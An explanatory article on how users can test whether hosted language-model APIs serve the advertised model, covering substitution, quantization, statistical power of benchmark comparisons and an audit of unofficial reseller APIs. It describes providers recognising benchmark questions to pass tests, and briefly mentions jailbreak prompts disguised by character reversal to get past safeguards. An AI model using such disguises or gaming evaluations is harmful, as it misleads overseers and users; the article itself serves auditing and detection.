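# Testing hosted AI models with benchmark questions, and how providers can game the test by recognising it

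## How can the model that answers differ from the model that was advertised?

A large language model produces text by predicting what comes next, one word fragment (or token) at a time. Many of the best models are too large for ordinary computers, and their developers often keep them private, so most people use hosted models, which run on someone else's computers. The provider is whoever runs the service that returns the answers. A program sends prompts to the provider through an API (application programming interface), and the user usually pays by the token.

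The user picks a model by name but cannot see which model wrote the answer. It may be the claimed model, which is the one the provider says is answering, or a substitute, which is another model or an altered version of the claimed one. A common check is to send the service a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and compare the result with the score published for the claimed model. This check needs no help from the provider, but many benchmarks are public, and a provider that recognises the questions can send them to the claimed model while using a cheaper one for all other requests.

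### What an API shows and what it hides

A request contains a prompt, a model name and usually some settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. The provider returns the text and a label naming a model, which its own software fills in. Some services add log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists what eleven providers offered in March 2025. Seven returned log probabilities in some form, ranging from the twenty most likely tokens at each position (OpenAI and DeepSeek) to a single token (Together.ai and Cohere). Anthropic, Mistral, AWS Bedrock and Nebius returned none. Providers can also withdraw this information, and several major ones restricted a related feature after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full set of token scores.

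*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces a request through a reseller. The reseller receives the prompt and settings, may rewrite both, and forwards them to whatever model it chooses, all out of the user's sight.

How far a provider can depart from the advertised model depends on the type of provider. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic serve their own models. Independent hosts run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so a tester can run a genuine copy and compare the two. Gateways such as OpenRouter offer many providers through one interface and disclose where they send each request.

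*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shadow APIs" for unofficial services that resell proprietary models in regions where the developer does not offer them. The resellers use their own credentials and do not document where the answers come from. Customers turn to them because official access is expensive or unavailable. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 of these services, 15 of them run by individuals with no verifiable identity. Because the models are proprietary, a tester cannot run a genuine copy and must compare the reseller with the developer's own API.

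### Substituting another model

The obvious way for a provider to save money is to answer with a smaller model. In Cai and colleagues' example, a provider sells Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, but answers with the 70-billion-parameter version from the same family. Prices from the Chinese developer DeepSeek give a rough idea of the incentive. In August 2026 it set a peak-hour price of 27 yuan per million output tokens for its V4 Pro model, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026). Its V4.1 Flash model cost 8 yuan at peak hours, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). A reseller that charged the V4 Pro price and bought Flash instead would keep 19 of every 27 yuan.

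A provider may also switch models for reasons other than profit. When the requested model is overloaded, Cai and colleagues note, a provider may reroute requests to a variant with spare capacity. Perplexity, a search service whose subscribers can choose among several developers' models, has faced complaints about switching models. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, blamed an engineering bug and said that the service sometimes used fallback models at peak demand or after an error, according to the company blog remio. A proposed class action alleges that Perplexity rerouted queries to less capable models without adequate disclosure, according to Daily Journal's *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits* (2026).

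Serving a model from another family, such as Mistral in place of Llama, saves money if that model is cheaper to run. The swap can also result from a fallback rule or a routing mistake. A fine-tuned version costs about as much to run as the original, because further training on new data doesn't change a model's size, so the more likely innocent explanation is load balancing between variants. Miao and colleagues raise the worse possibility that an operator could use undisclosed fine-tuning to plant harmful behaviour.

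### Altering the same model

Quantization keeps the same model but stores its parameters at lower numerical precision. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a study of gateways, therefore treats serving a model at 4 bits instead of 16 as the main way to cut costs without changing the model. This seldom happens by accident, since someone has to choose which version to load, but a host may make that choice openly. Sometimes the developer has already quantized the model. According to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide for people who run that model, the parameters DeepSeek published are a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, with a few parts at 16 bits. A host that serves that file unchanged has substituted nothing, so the precision served has to be compared with the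 precision the provider advertised.

Providers can also change a model's answers without changing its parameters, by using a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's text and often hidden from the user. In April 2026 Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, that capped final responses at 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one evaluation fell by 3% for two models, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days. Anthropic presented the loss of quality as unintended. Shorter answers take less computing, although a longer hidden prompt adds some.

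The same post covers a cut in reasoning effort, the amount of working-out a model does before it answers. Less reasoning uses fewer tokens, which lowers the provider's costs. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium on March 4, citing long delays, and reversed the change on April 7 after complaints. It had announced the change inside the product, and Claude Code users could switch back. Fortune (2026) reported that customers paying for the Pro version of Cowork, another Anthropic product, or for the desktop version of Claude could not change the default. None of these changes affected the API, so a benchmark run through it in those weeks would have found nothing wrong, even though people using the products were getting worse answers from the same models.

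Updates are harder to classify, because a model name often points to whatever version is newest. DeepSeek's *Change Log* shows the name "deepseek-chat" moving from V2.5 to V3, V3.1, V3.2 and V4 Flash between September 2024 and April 2026. An update can raise or lower the price and change scores substantially. On October 17, 2026, DeepSeek replaced the September version behind "deepseek-flash", and the score without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, rose from 36.8 to 42.6. DeepSeek announced all of these updates. If it hadn't announced the October one, a tester with the September score would have seen an unexplained rise, and an independent host still running the September version would have fallen short of the October score for no apparent reason.

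The difference can also be accidental. Anthropic traced a fall in the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 to bugs. One of them, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, according to InfoQ (2025). In *Model output quality* (2025), a notice posted at the time, Anthropic said it never deliberately lowers quality because of demand. Users could see that the answers were worse, but they couldn't check this claim because only Anthropic could see the cause.

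Honest providers differ from one another even when their services have no faults. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, examined services offering two open-weight models through OpenRouter. It classed 26 services as plain and honest. Another ten used roughly 4-bit parameters, documented adding their own system prompt, or ignored the temperature the user requested. One developer's own service appeared to apply a penalty that discourages the model from repeating tokens, which changes the text even though its purpose is not to save money.

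### Routing that the provider discloses

Some providers send requests to a different model and say so. For example, separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. At launch, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 replied instead if the classifiers detected cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities by training on its answers. Anthropic said it would tell users whenever this happened, and that it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

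Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company's apps label each answer with the model that wrote it, and that the replacement answer is charged at the replacement model's rate. On the API, a blocked request stops unless the customer has set up a switch to another model. Someone who ran a biology benchmark on Fable 5 could therefore collect a mixture of two models' answers, or some blanks, and record a low score even though Anthropic had hidden nothing.

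On September 10, 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced that from September 14 it would send every V4 Pro request to V4.1 Flash and charge the lower Flash price. It later withdrew the plan, citing user demand, and wrote in its change log that V4 Pro would remain available on the existing billing terms. Accounts of the case often miss this reversal. DeepSeek did redirect the old names of the retired V4 Flash to V4.1 Flash.

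Customers had some reason to object even to a cheaper and newer model. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4.1 Flash scored 90.6 to V4 Pro's 87.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, but 36.8 to V4 Pro's 42.7 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. A substitute can be better at one task and worse at another, so customers need to know about it to decide whether it suits theirs. Detection is needed when the provider names and bills for one model but quietly runs another, leaving the customer no such choice.

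### The question a tester is asking

Cai and colleagues put the problem in a form that a statistical test can address. Let x be a prompt and y an answer. Because a model normally chooses tokens with some randomness, the same prompt can produce different answers, and what characterises the model is how often each one appears. P_spec(y|x) is the probability that the claimed model gives answer y to prompt x. P_actual(y|x) is the probability that the service gives it. The provider is honest if

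P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for all prompts x that users send.

If the claimed model and the service give answers at different rates for some prompts, a substitution has occurred. Suppose the prompt asks for a random number from 1 to 10, and the claimed model picks 7 in 40% of runs while the service picks it in 15%. A few hundred answers would make the difference clear, though a single answer of 7 would prove very little.

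In practice, the definition must account for the model's settings, since a change of temperature alone alters the probabilities. Miao and colleagues therefore include the settings c and compare P(y|x,c) for the advertised model and the one that answers. *API-TAIL* allows more than one correct distribution, counting a provider as honest if the claimed model could have produced the answers under any of a range of legitimate settings. Miao and colleagues also point out that text alone is not enough to tell whether a difference comes from a substitute model, an undisclosed search tool or some other change to the service. Zhang and colleagues add that a mismatch does not establish what the operator intended.

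The words "that users send" carry a good deal of weight. A tester cannot send every prompt that users send, and so sends a sample and assumes that the provider treats the rest in the same way. Miao and colleagues' account of mixed routing, in which some requests go to the claimed model and others to a substitute, shows what that assumption involves. Let r(x) be the probability that prompt x goes to the substitute, and P_alt(y|x) the substitute's distribution of answers. Leaving the settings aside,

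P_actual(y|x) = [1 − r(x)] × P_spec(y|x) + r(x) × P_alt(y|x).

If r(x) is 0.5 for every prompt, about half of the tester's answers come from the substitute, as do about half of everyone else's, so the tester's sample is representative. But r(x) may vary with the prompt, the customer's service tier, the load on the system, or how much a request looks like a test. A tester who sends questions at a quiet hour may never get the substitute that customers get at the busiest hour. In the extreme case, r(x) is 0 for every benchmark question and 1 for every other prompt. The two distributions then match on every question the tester asks, while ordinary users never reach the model they are paying for.

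## How does a user test a hosted model with benchmark questions, and how small a change can the test show?

If the provider treats benchmark questions like any other prompts, about a hundred questions can be enough to detect a much smaller model, but a lightly quantized copy can pass a test with thousands.

### Where the method came from

Cai and colleagues trace benchmark-based detection to *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which studied model updates rather than fraud. Chen and colleagues put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, all available through OpenAI's API. In one task, the models had to decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

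A tester can easily misread a score. The June version of GPT-4 had mostly stopped working through the steps, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. It called almost every number composite, so it scored about 50%, because half the numbers were composite. The same model would have scored nearly 100% on a set with no primes.

On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that passed the tests as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks that the grading site could not run. When Chen and colleagues stripped out the marks, 70% of the June answers passed, so the newer version was better at the task. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's score fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some went from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, so the score showed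 only the net change.

### Running the test

The tester first chooses questions that a program can grade and that the claimed model and its likely substitute answer correctly at different rates. Questions that both models nearly always get right, or nearly always get wrong, are of little use. Either model may score higher, as happened with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and V4 Pro, so the tester should look for a rise in the score as well as a fall.

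Long answers can reveal faults that short answers don't. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes checks that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published so that people could test how other companies host its open-weight Kimi models. One check, an image-reading benchmark, takes five minutes. Another is AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, which Moonshot included because the long solutions expose quantization damage and certain memory bugs. Running all the checks took about 15 hours on two servers, each with eight GPUs (the processors that run these models).

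Next the tester needs a score to compare with. This is either the reported score or the result of a reference run, in which the tester puts the same questions to a copy or service trusted to be the claimed model. In both cases the conditions have to match:

- **Prompt template.** This is the fixed wording around each question. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, tried three templates on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Scores for the same model moved by 2 to 10 percentage points. They used only 50 questions per template, so even the 10-point difference came from five answers, but it was larger than any effect of quantization that they observed.
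- **Temperature and related settings.** Moonshot received many reports of odd scores from hosts and traced a significant portion to wrong settings. Its own API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering. Top-p limits the model's choice to the likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to the stated share.
- **Reasoning effort.** The programmer Simon Willison had to state an effort level ("low") when he ran OpenAI's published tests for its open-weight gpt-oss models on his own laptop in 2025. A reference run at high effort would have been a poor match for his result.
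- **Output limit.** Kimi allows up to 98,304 tokens for an AIME answer. With a much lower limit, the service may cut a solution off before the model reaches its answer, and the grader will count it as wrong.
- **Grader.** The program that extracts and marks the answers must cope with the format of both services. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the researchers threw out an MMLU result for a gpt-oss model because their software could not parse the format of its answers.

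The tester then runs the questions, repeats them if the budget allows, and decides whether the gap is too large to be chance. It helps to set the rule for that decision beforehand. Zhuang and colleagues propose that testers write down what they are estimating, the false alarm rate and statistical power they want, how often they expect the two versions to disagree, and the smallest effect the test can therefore detect. They also ask testers to commit to keeping the result for every question. At a 5% false alarm rate, someone who checks 20 honest services should expect to wrongly accuse one of them.

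### Why a reference run is better than a reported score

A reported score is free to use, but the tester may not know the conditions it was measured under or be able to reproduce them. Moonshot reports an AIME score of 98.4, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem, and gives the temperature, top-p and output limit. That is more detail than accompanies many published scores, but Moonshot doesn't give the exact prompt or the model's answers to each question.

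A reference run lets the tester control all of this by sending both services the same prompts in the same week and marking the answers with the same program. An error in the grader will then often affect both scores about equally. The tester also gets an answer to every question from both services, which allows the much more sensitive comparison described below. If a developer updates a model without changing its name, as DeepSeek does, the reference run should use the developer's API on the same day or a dated copy of the parameters.

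A tester can't always run a trusted reference copy of the model. Running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware, and for a proprietary model the tester has to rely on the developer's own API, with no independent way to check the developer. A reference run also has random error, and treating a reported score as exact ignores that error, which makes the test look more precise than it is.

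### What Cai and colleagues measured

Cai and colleagues tested whether benchmarks could detect that a provider is serving a quantized copy. They compared each of five open-weight models at full precision with a copy in FP8, a format that uses 8 bits per number. They ran MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) at a temperature of 0.5.

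| Model | MMLU: full / FP8 | GSM8K: full / FP8 | MATH: full / FP8 | GPQA: full / FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62.76 / 62.30 | 65.43 / 61.64 | 20.43 / 15.24 | 22.60 / 20.20 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.17 / 77.84 | 88.36 / 87.49 | 35.57 / 35.61 | 29.55 / 33.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.86 / 71.89 | 81.84 / 79.51 | 33.34 / 32.56 | 28.79 / 27.78 |
| Qwen2-72B | 82.17 / 81.99 | 86.83 / 86.85 | 37.40 / 37.66 | 30.05 / 31.06 |
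| Mistral-7B | 59.12 / 58.70 | 35.96 / 32.30 | 9.01 / 7.62 | 21.59 / 22.73 |

On MMLU, no quantized copy was more than half a point below the original. In seven of the 20 comparisons the quantized copy scored higher, in one case by 3.66 points. By contrast, Llama-3-8B scored 15.41 points below Llama-3-70B on MMLU, so substituting the smaller model for the larger one would have been obvious.

The figures for the other three benchmarks are much less certain than those for MMLU. For MMLU, Cai and colleagues calculated the probability of each answer letter and drew from those probabilities 100 times, which gave a standard deviation between runs of less than 0.2 points. They ran the others only four times each, and the standard deviation reached 6.41 points for Mistral-7B on GSM8K. Several of the FP8 results have a standard deviation of exactly zero, including the five-point fall for Llama-3-8B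 on MATH, the largest effect of quantization in the table. Identical scores would be surprising from four independent random runs over more than a thousand questions, which suggests that those runs repeated the same random choices.

Cai and colleagues found that scores varied little between runs at temperatures up to 1, and argued that a tester could therefore notice a result even slightly below the published one. Their own table makes this more plausible when the substitute is a smaller model than when it is a quantized copy. But a high temperature can also lower a score, so a dishonest provider can use it to explain a low result. If the provider doesn't disclose the temperature, the tester can't tell whether a low score comes from that setting or from a substitute.

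A tester with a reference copy can partly check whether temperature explains a low score. They can run the copy at several temperatures and see whether any of them reproduces the service's score. If only an unreasonably high temperature does, this innocent explanation is hard to believe. But an ordinary temperature may well explain a small shortfall.

### How many questions the test needs

The score on a benchmark is an estimate, because a different selection of questions would have given a slightly different result. If a model answers a share p of all possible questions of this kind correctly, its score on n of them has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out. For two separate runs the variances add up, so the standard error of the gap between them is

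√([p1(1−p1) + p2(1−p2)]/n).

Here p1 is the claimed model's true score and p2 the service's. To keep false alarms to 5%, the tester reports a difference only when the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To catch a real difference 80% of the time, the true gap has to be a further 0.84 standard errors beyond that point. The total is 2.8, whose square is 7.84, and solving for n gives the number of questions needed in each run:

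n = 7.84 × [p1(1−p1) + p2(1−p2)] / (p1−p2)².

On MMLU, Llama-3-70B scores 0.7817 (p1) and Llama-3-8B scores 0.6276 (p2). The bracket is 0.404 and the squared gap is 0.0237, so n is about 134 questions. For the FP8 copy of Llama-3-70B, p2 is 0.7784. The bracket hardly changes, but the squared gap falls to 0.0000109, so n rises to about 247,000. MMLU has only about 14,000 questions. Two separate runs of the full set can reliably detect a gap of about 1.4 percentage points, which is about four times the gap between Llama-3-70B and its FP8 copy.

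The same formula applied to other results gives a sense of the range:

| Comparison | Scores | Questions needed per run | Questions in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B against Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 78.17 and 62.76 | 134 | about 14,000 |
| Llama-3-8B against its FP8 copy, MATH | 20.43 and 15.24 | about 850 | 5,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B against a 4-bit copy, GSM8K | 85.8 and 82.0 | about 1,460 | 1,319 |
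| Llama-3-70B against its FP8 copy, GSM8K | 88.36 and 87.49 | about 22,000 | 1,319 |
| Llama-3-70B against its FP8 copy, MMLU | 78.17 and 77.84 | about 247,000 | about 14,000 |

The third row uses scores from *Inference for Reasoning Models*, and the other rows use scores from Cai and colleagues. All the scores are estimates, so the small gaps in particular could be quite inaccurate.

Because the gap is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. Mixed routing therefore makes a provider much harder to catch. If it sends a random half of all requests to Llama-3-8B, the expected gap on MMLU halves and the tester needs about 500 questions instead of 134. If it sends a fifth, the tester needs about 2,950. MMLU has well over that many questions, and the provider saves much less money.

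### Comparing the answers question by question

The calculation above treats the two runs as if they used unrelated sets of questions. In practice, a tester sends the same questions to both services. Most of the uncertainty in a score comes from which questions happen to be hard, and a hard question lowers both scores. Pairing, which means comparing the two answers to each question, removes this shared uncertainty from the measured difference between the services. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance.

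*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) compares versions of two open-weight models from Cloudflare, Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) and Clef (27 billion). Both models pick one option from a fixed list and don't write text. Each version of each model answered the same 31,275 public questions. Clef-flash's accuracy fell from 82.2% at 16 bits to 82.0% in FP8, a loss of 0.20 points.

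If two separate sets of questions had given those scores, the 95% interval around the loss would have run from about −0.8 to +0.4 points, and nobody could have said whether FP8 made any difference. The paired results are much clearer. The FP8 version got 193 questions wrong that the original got right, and 129 right that the original got wrong. On all the others, the two were both right or both wrong. If the versions were equally good, the 322 questions that split them should divide about evenly. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, checks whether they do:

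z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = (193 − 129)/√322 = 3.6,

where b is the number of questions that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right. Anything beyond 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The paired interval Blagojevich and Sunderland report, from −0.32 to −0.09 points, excludes zero.

Zhuang and colleagues give a rule for planning such a test. If d is the share of questions that exactly one of the two versions gets right, and δ is the gap in accuracy to detect, then

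n = 7.84 × d/δ²

questions are enough. For Clef-flash in FP8, d is 1.03% and the rule gives about 19,000 questions, where the unpaired formula gives about 550,000. The FP8 copy of Clef split from its original on 1.44% of questions. If Llama-3-70B's FP8 copy disagreed with the original about as rarely as these two did, 7,400 to 10,300 questions would be enough to detect its 0.33-point loss on MMLU, and MMLU has that many.

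That estimate is optimistic for a model that writes text, because choosing tokens at random makes even two identical models disagree sometimes. The more often they disagree by chance, the larger d becomes and the less pairing helps. Zhuang and colleagues assume a d of 10% in their main example, which makes the smallest detectable effect 8.9 points for 100 questions and 4.0 points for 500. They couldn't check this assumption because they hadn't kept the answers to each question in their own experiment.

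Comparing answers question by question can also reveal a substitution that barely changes the score. A 4-bit version of Clef gave a different answer from the original on 1,000 of the 31,275 questions (3.2%). Of those changes, 436 turned a right answer wrong, 430 turned a wrong answer right, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another, so the score fell by only six questions. A comparison of scores would have missed this version however carefully the tester ran it, but the share of changed answers was several times the 0.5% caused by changing only the software that ran the model.

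The changes also cluster on questions where the original model is unsure. For Clef-flash, Blagojevich and Sunderland found that 98% of the answers FP8 changed were on the 16% of questions where the original gave its top option a probability below 0.7. A tester who can read those probabilities from a reference copy could send only these questions to the service. If right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes cluster as strongly as changes in general, the tester would need about 3,200 questions for Clef-flash in FP8 instead of 19,000.

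### Asking the same question more than once

A tester can get more data from a small benchmark by repeating its questions. OpenAI's published tests for gpt-oss ask each of the 30 AIME problems eight times, according to Willison, which gives 240 answers. Using n = 240 in the formula would overstate the test's precision, because a model that can't solve a problem will probably fail it all eight times, and the last seven failures add very little information.

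Miller splits the uncertainty into two parts. One part comes from which questions are in the benchmark and the other from the randomness of the model's answers. With K attempts at each of n questions,

variance of the score = (V + W/K)/n,

where V is the variance in difficulty between questions and W the average variance between answers to the same question. More attempts shrink only W. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Two attempts then cut the variance by a third and four attempts cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. For 30 questions with eight attempts each, the standard error is 5.9 points. Counting the 240 answers as independent would give 3.2 points, and the tester would raise far too many alarms.

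This matters most when the tester compares scores from different questions or wants to draw conclusions about questions outside the test. A tester checking whether a provider has substituted another model only needs to know whether the two services succeed equally often on the same questions. If both run the same model, each question is equally hard for both, so V drops out of the difference and repeats keep reducing the remaining noise. Moonshot's 32 attempts at each AIME problem make sense for this purpose. With a score near 98.4 and 960 answers from each service, a tester could detect a difference of about 1.6 points on those 30 problems, though the difference might not carry over to other problems.

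In the MMLU results of Cai and colleagues, the standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.15 points for Llama-3-70B and its FP8 copy come only from the randomness of the answers, since every run used the same questions. About three full passes through MMLU on each service, or 42,000 answers from each, would therefore give an 80% chance of detecting the 0.33-point gap. That is far fewer than 247,000, though Cai and colleagues point out that rate limits and budgets usually rule out extensive repeats.

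Related questions cause a milder version of the same problem. A model that correctly answers one question about a passage is more likely to answer the others about it correctly, and the same is true of one question translated into several languages. When Miller allowed for this on the reading benchmark DROP, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of randomness. The model at temperature 0 behaves differently from the model that customers use, and a question it would have answered correctly 60% of the time may become one it always gets right, so the difference between questions grows. Temperature 0 also doesn't make the text repeatable across services. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with the models set to always choose the most likely token, and the hosts' answers never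 exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies.

### Quantization in newer models

Results from 2026 suggest that 8-bit copies are still very hard to detect from their scores, while 4-bit copies lose a little more. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-weight models, compares the released FP8 versions with the 16-bit originals. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 89.6 in FP8 and 89.5 at 16 bits over seven benchmarks, and the 375-billion-parameter model stayed within 0.7 points on every benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 1.2 points on average. In NVFP4, a 4-bit format from NVIDIA, the two larger models lost 1.1 and 0.6 points.

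*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar results for another model, with FP8 keeping 99.93% of the median benchmark score and NVFP4 98.98%. It also warns that scores on small benchmarks and long multi-step tasks can shift by 1 to 2 points from one run to the next, so a single run of each version could easily hide or reverse the effect of NVFP4. Both reports come from developers with an interest in showing that their compressed models work well, but the small losses agree with what Cai and colleagues found on MMLU.

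Quantization lowers scores more for small models and on mathematics. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, an NVFP4 copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.8 points lower than the original on GSM8K and 1.3 points lower on MMLU, using 200 questions from each benchmark. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), the scores of 4-bit Qwen3 and Phi-4 models usually changed little on general benchmarks but fell further on reasoning benchmarks. Most of the drops for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 were under 4 points, but the 4-billion-parameter version had a large drop on AIME 2025. Three-bit copies scored lower than 4-bit ones.

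The benchmarks whose scores drop most under quantization tend to have few questions and long, expensive answers. MMLU has thousands of questions with short answers, but quantization barely changes its scores.

### Honest differences between services

More questions and careful pairing reduce random error, but they don't remove differences that have an innocent cause, which a very sensitive test will also detect. The most important such cause is probably the inference engine, the software that loads and runs a model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on five popular engines and on a reference program. They kept the parameters, prompts and hardware the same, stored the parameters at 16 bits and set the temperature to 0.

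For DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, the GSM8K score ranged from 61.87 to 78.47 depending on the engine. This 16.6-point spread is larger than the gap between Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B on MMLU. The lowest score came from Ollama, an engine popular for running models at home. Ollama also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 84.23 to 74.30. Without Ollama, the largest spread on GSM8K was about five points. Several models' scores barely changed, and Qwen3 4B's stayed within 0.38 points across every engine.

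Pape and colleagues attribute part of the variation to differences in the engines' default settings, which a user can correct. The rest comes from small numerical differences. If one of these changes a token early in an answer, everything after it can change. This may explain why reasoning models, which give long answers, were the most affected. Ollama and the reference program disagreed on 27% of DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B's GSM8K answers.

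Blagojevich and Sunderland found a far smaller effect with Clef and Clef-flash. Changing the engine altered at most 0.5% of answers on the full set and moved accuracy by no more than 0.02 points. Those models make one choice and stop, so an early difference can't grow. They also found that restarting the server for an NVFP4 version, with the same model and settings, could change up to 0.9% of the answers in a smaller set of 2,400. This restart noise differed between models and formats, so they recommend measuring it separately for each version. They also recommend repeating the measurement, because one pair of runs on Clef differed on 4 answers and another on 22.

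Hosted services combine many such differences. *Token Arena* (2026) recorded scores between 41.5 and 51.0 on AIME 2025 across 19 services offering gpt-oss-120B. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gap between the lowest and highest scores is about three problems.

A tester can allow for this by running the reference copy on two or three common engines, restarting it once or twice, and measuring how much its scores differ. Only a gap larger than that difference counts against the provider. If genuine copies of Llama-3-70B differed by as much as 2 points on MMLU, the tester would have to show that the service's shortfall was greater than 2 points. Detecting a substituted Llama-3-8B would then take about 180 questions instead of 134, which is little extra work. The FP8 copy's shortfall of 0.33 points is within the 2-point margin, so no number of questions would expose it by its score.

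## What have benchmark tests of real services found?

An audit of unofficial resellers found scores 40 points or more below those of the developer's own API, far larger than the differences between honest services. Gaps between hosts of open-weight models have mostly been smaller. In the best-documented failure, the model was genuine but the software around it garbled the prompts.

### The shadow API audit

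Zhang and colleagues found the shadow APIs in code published with papers from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used a shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for the same web addresses and eventually found all 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Of those papers, 116 had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals, so any substitution could have affected published research.

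Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 services, which they label A, E and H. They chose popular services that anyone could use and that sold all the models they wanted to test, so the results may not apply to the other 14. Each service sold the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, making 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model sold by one service). For reference, Zhang and colleagues sent the same prompts to the developers' own APIs, matching the settings where the services allowed it. They averaged the scores over three runs.

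Zhang and colleagues ran AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond on all eight models. On three of the models they also ran MedQA, which has 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, and a set of 571 legal reasoning questions from LegalBench. The table shows how many points lower each service scored than the official APIs, on average. The last column is calculated from their counts for the first run and leaves out Google's Gemini-2.5-flash.

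| Service | AIME and GPQA | MedQA and LegalBench | MedQA and LegalBench without Gemini-2.5-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.81 | 16.96 | 3.2 |
| E | 2.64 | 15.71 | 1.3 |
| H | 6.46 | 14.75 | 0.3 |

A few very large drops account for much of these averages. On AIME, Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40.00 points lower through service A than through Google, and DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 38.89 points lower than through DeepSeek. Over three runs of AIME's 30 problems, that is 36 and 35 fewer correct answers out of 90. In experiments by Pape and colleagues, changing the inference engine changed a score by at most 16.6 points, so an ordinary software difference probably doesn't explain these gaps. Service E's average shortfall of 2.64 points is small and could have an innocent cause, and on GPQA its GPT-5-mini scored 1.18 points higher than OpenAI's.

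Nearly all of the shortfall on the medical and legal questions came from Gemini-2.5-flash. It scored 83.82% on MedQA through Google and about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. On LegalBench, it scored 40.10 to 42.73 points lower through the shadow APIs. The MedQA results are too lopsided to be chance, since in the first run Google's API was right and service A wrong on 619 questions, while the reverse happened on only 22. The other two models mostly stayed close to their official scores, but DeepSeek-Chat scored 9.98 points lower on LegalBench through service A.

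The services also differed from the official APIs on safety tests. Zhang and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests from a benchmark called JailbreakBench, disguised in several ways meant to get past a model's safeguards, and had another model rate how harmful the answers were. With one disguise, which reverses the characters in the request, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through Google but only 0.67 to 0.68 through the shadow APIs, so a researcher who studied Gemini's safety through one of them would have thought it safer than it was. With another disguise, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through service A and 0.02 through OpenAI.

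### What the identity check found

Low scores don't show which model answered, so Zhang and colleagues also used fingerprinting, which sends chosen prompts to a service and compares its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one they advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but much less closely than the official API did.

| Claimed model | Service | Closest match |
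|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | A and E | Gemini-2.5-flash |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324, an older version |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat |

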